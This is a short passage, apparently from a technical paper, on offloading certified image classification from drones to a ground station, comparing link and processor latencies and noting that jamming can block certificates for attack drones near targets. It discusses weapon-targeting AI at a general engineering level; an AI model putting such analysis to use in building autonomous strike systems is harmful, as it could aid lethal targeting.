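A drone with a weak processor can leave certification to a ground station. An uncompressed 224 by 224 crop is 1.2 megabits, so it takes 1.2 seconds to send over a one-megabit-a-second link. An otherwise idle AGX Orin at the ground station then needs about 0.17 seconds for a short certification. The total, roughly 1.4 seconds, is much shorter than the 18 seconds on a Skynode S but no shorter than the 1.3 seconds on an Orin NX. Chakraborty and colleagues also point out that network delays use up part of the gain from offloading, although a data-centre card can run their YOLO detector at more than 1,000 images a second.

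Compressing the crop would save time but change the pixels. The certificate would then apply to the decompressed image, so the drone would have to classify that image instead of the original from its camera.

The ground station is least dependable when a weapon needs it most. Savva and colleagues list communication interruptions among the conditions that field devices must withstand, and an enemy who can jam the link can block every certificate without altering the image. A reconnaissance drone can store its images until the link returns, but an attack drone a few hundred metres from its target has to decide using whatever its own processor has finished computing.
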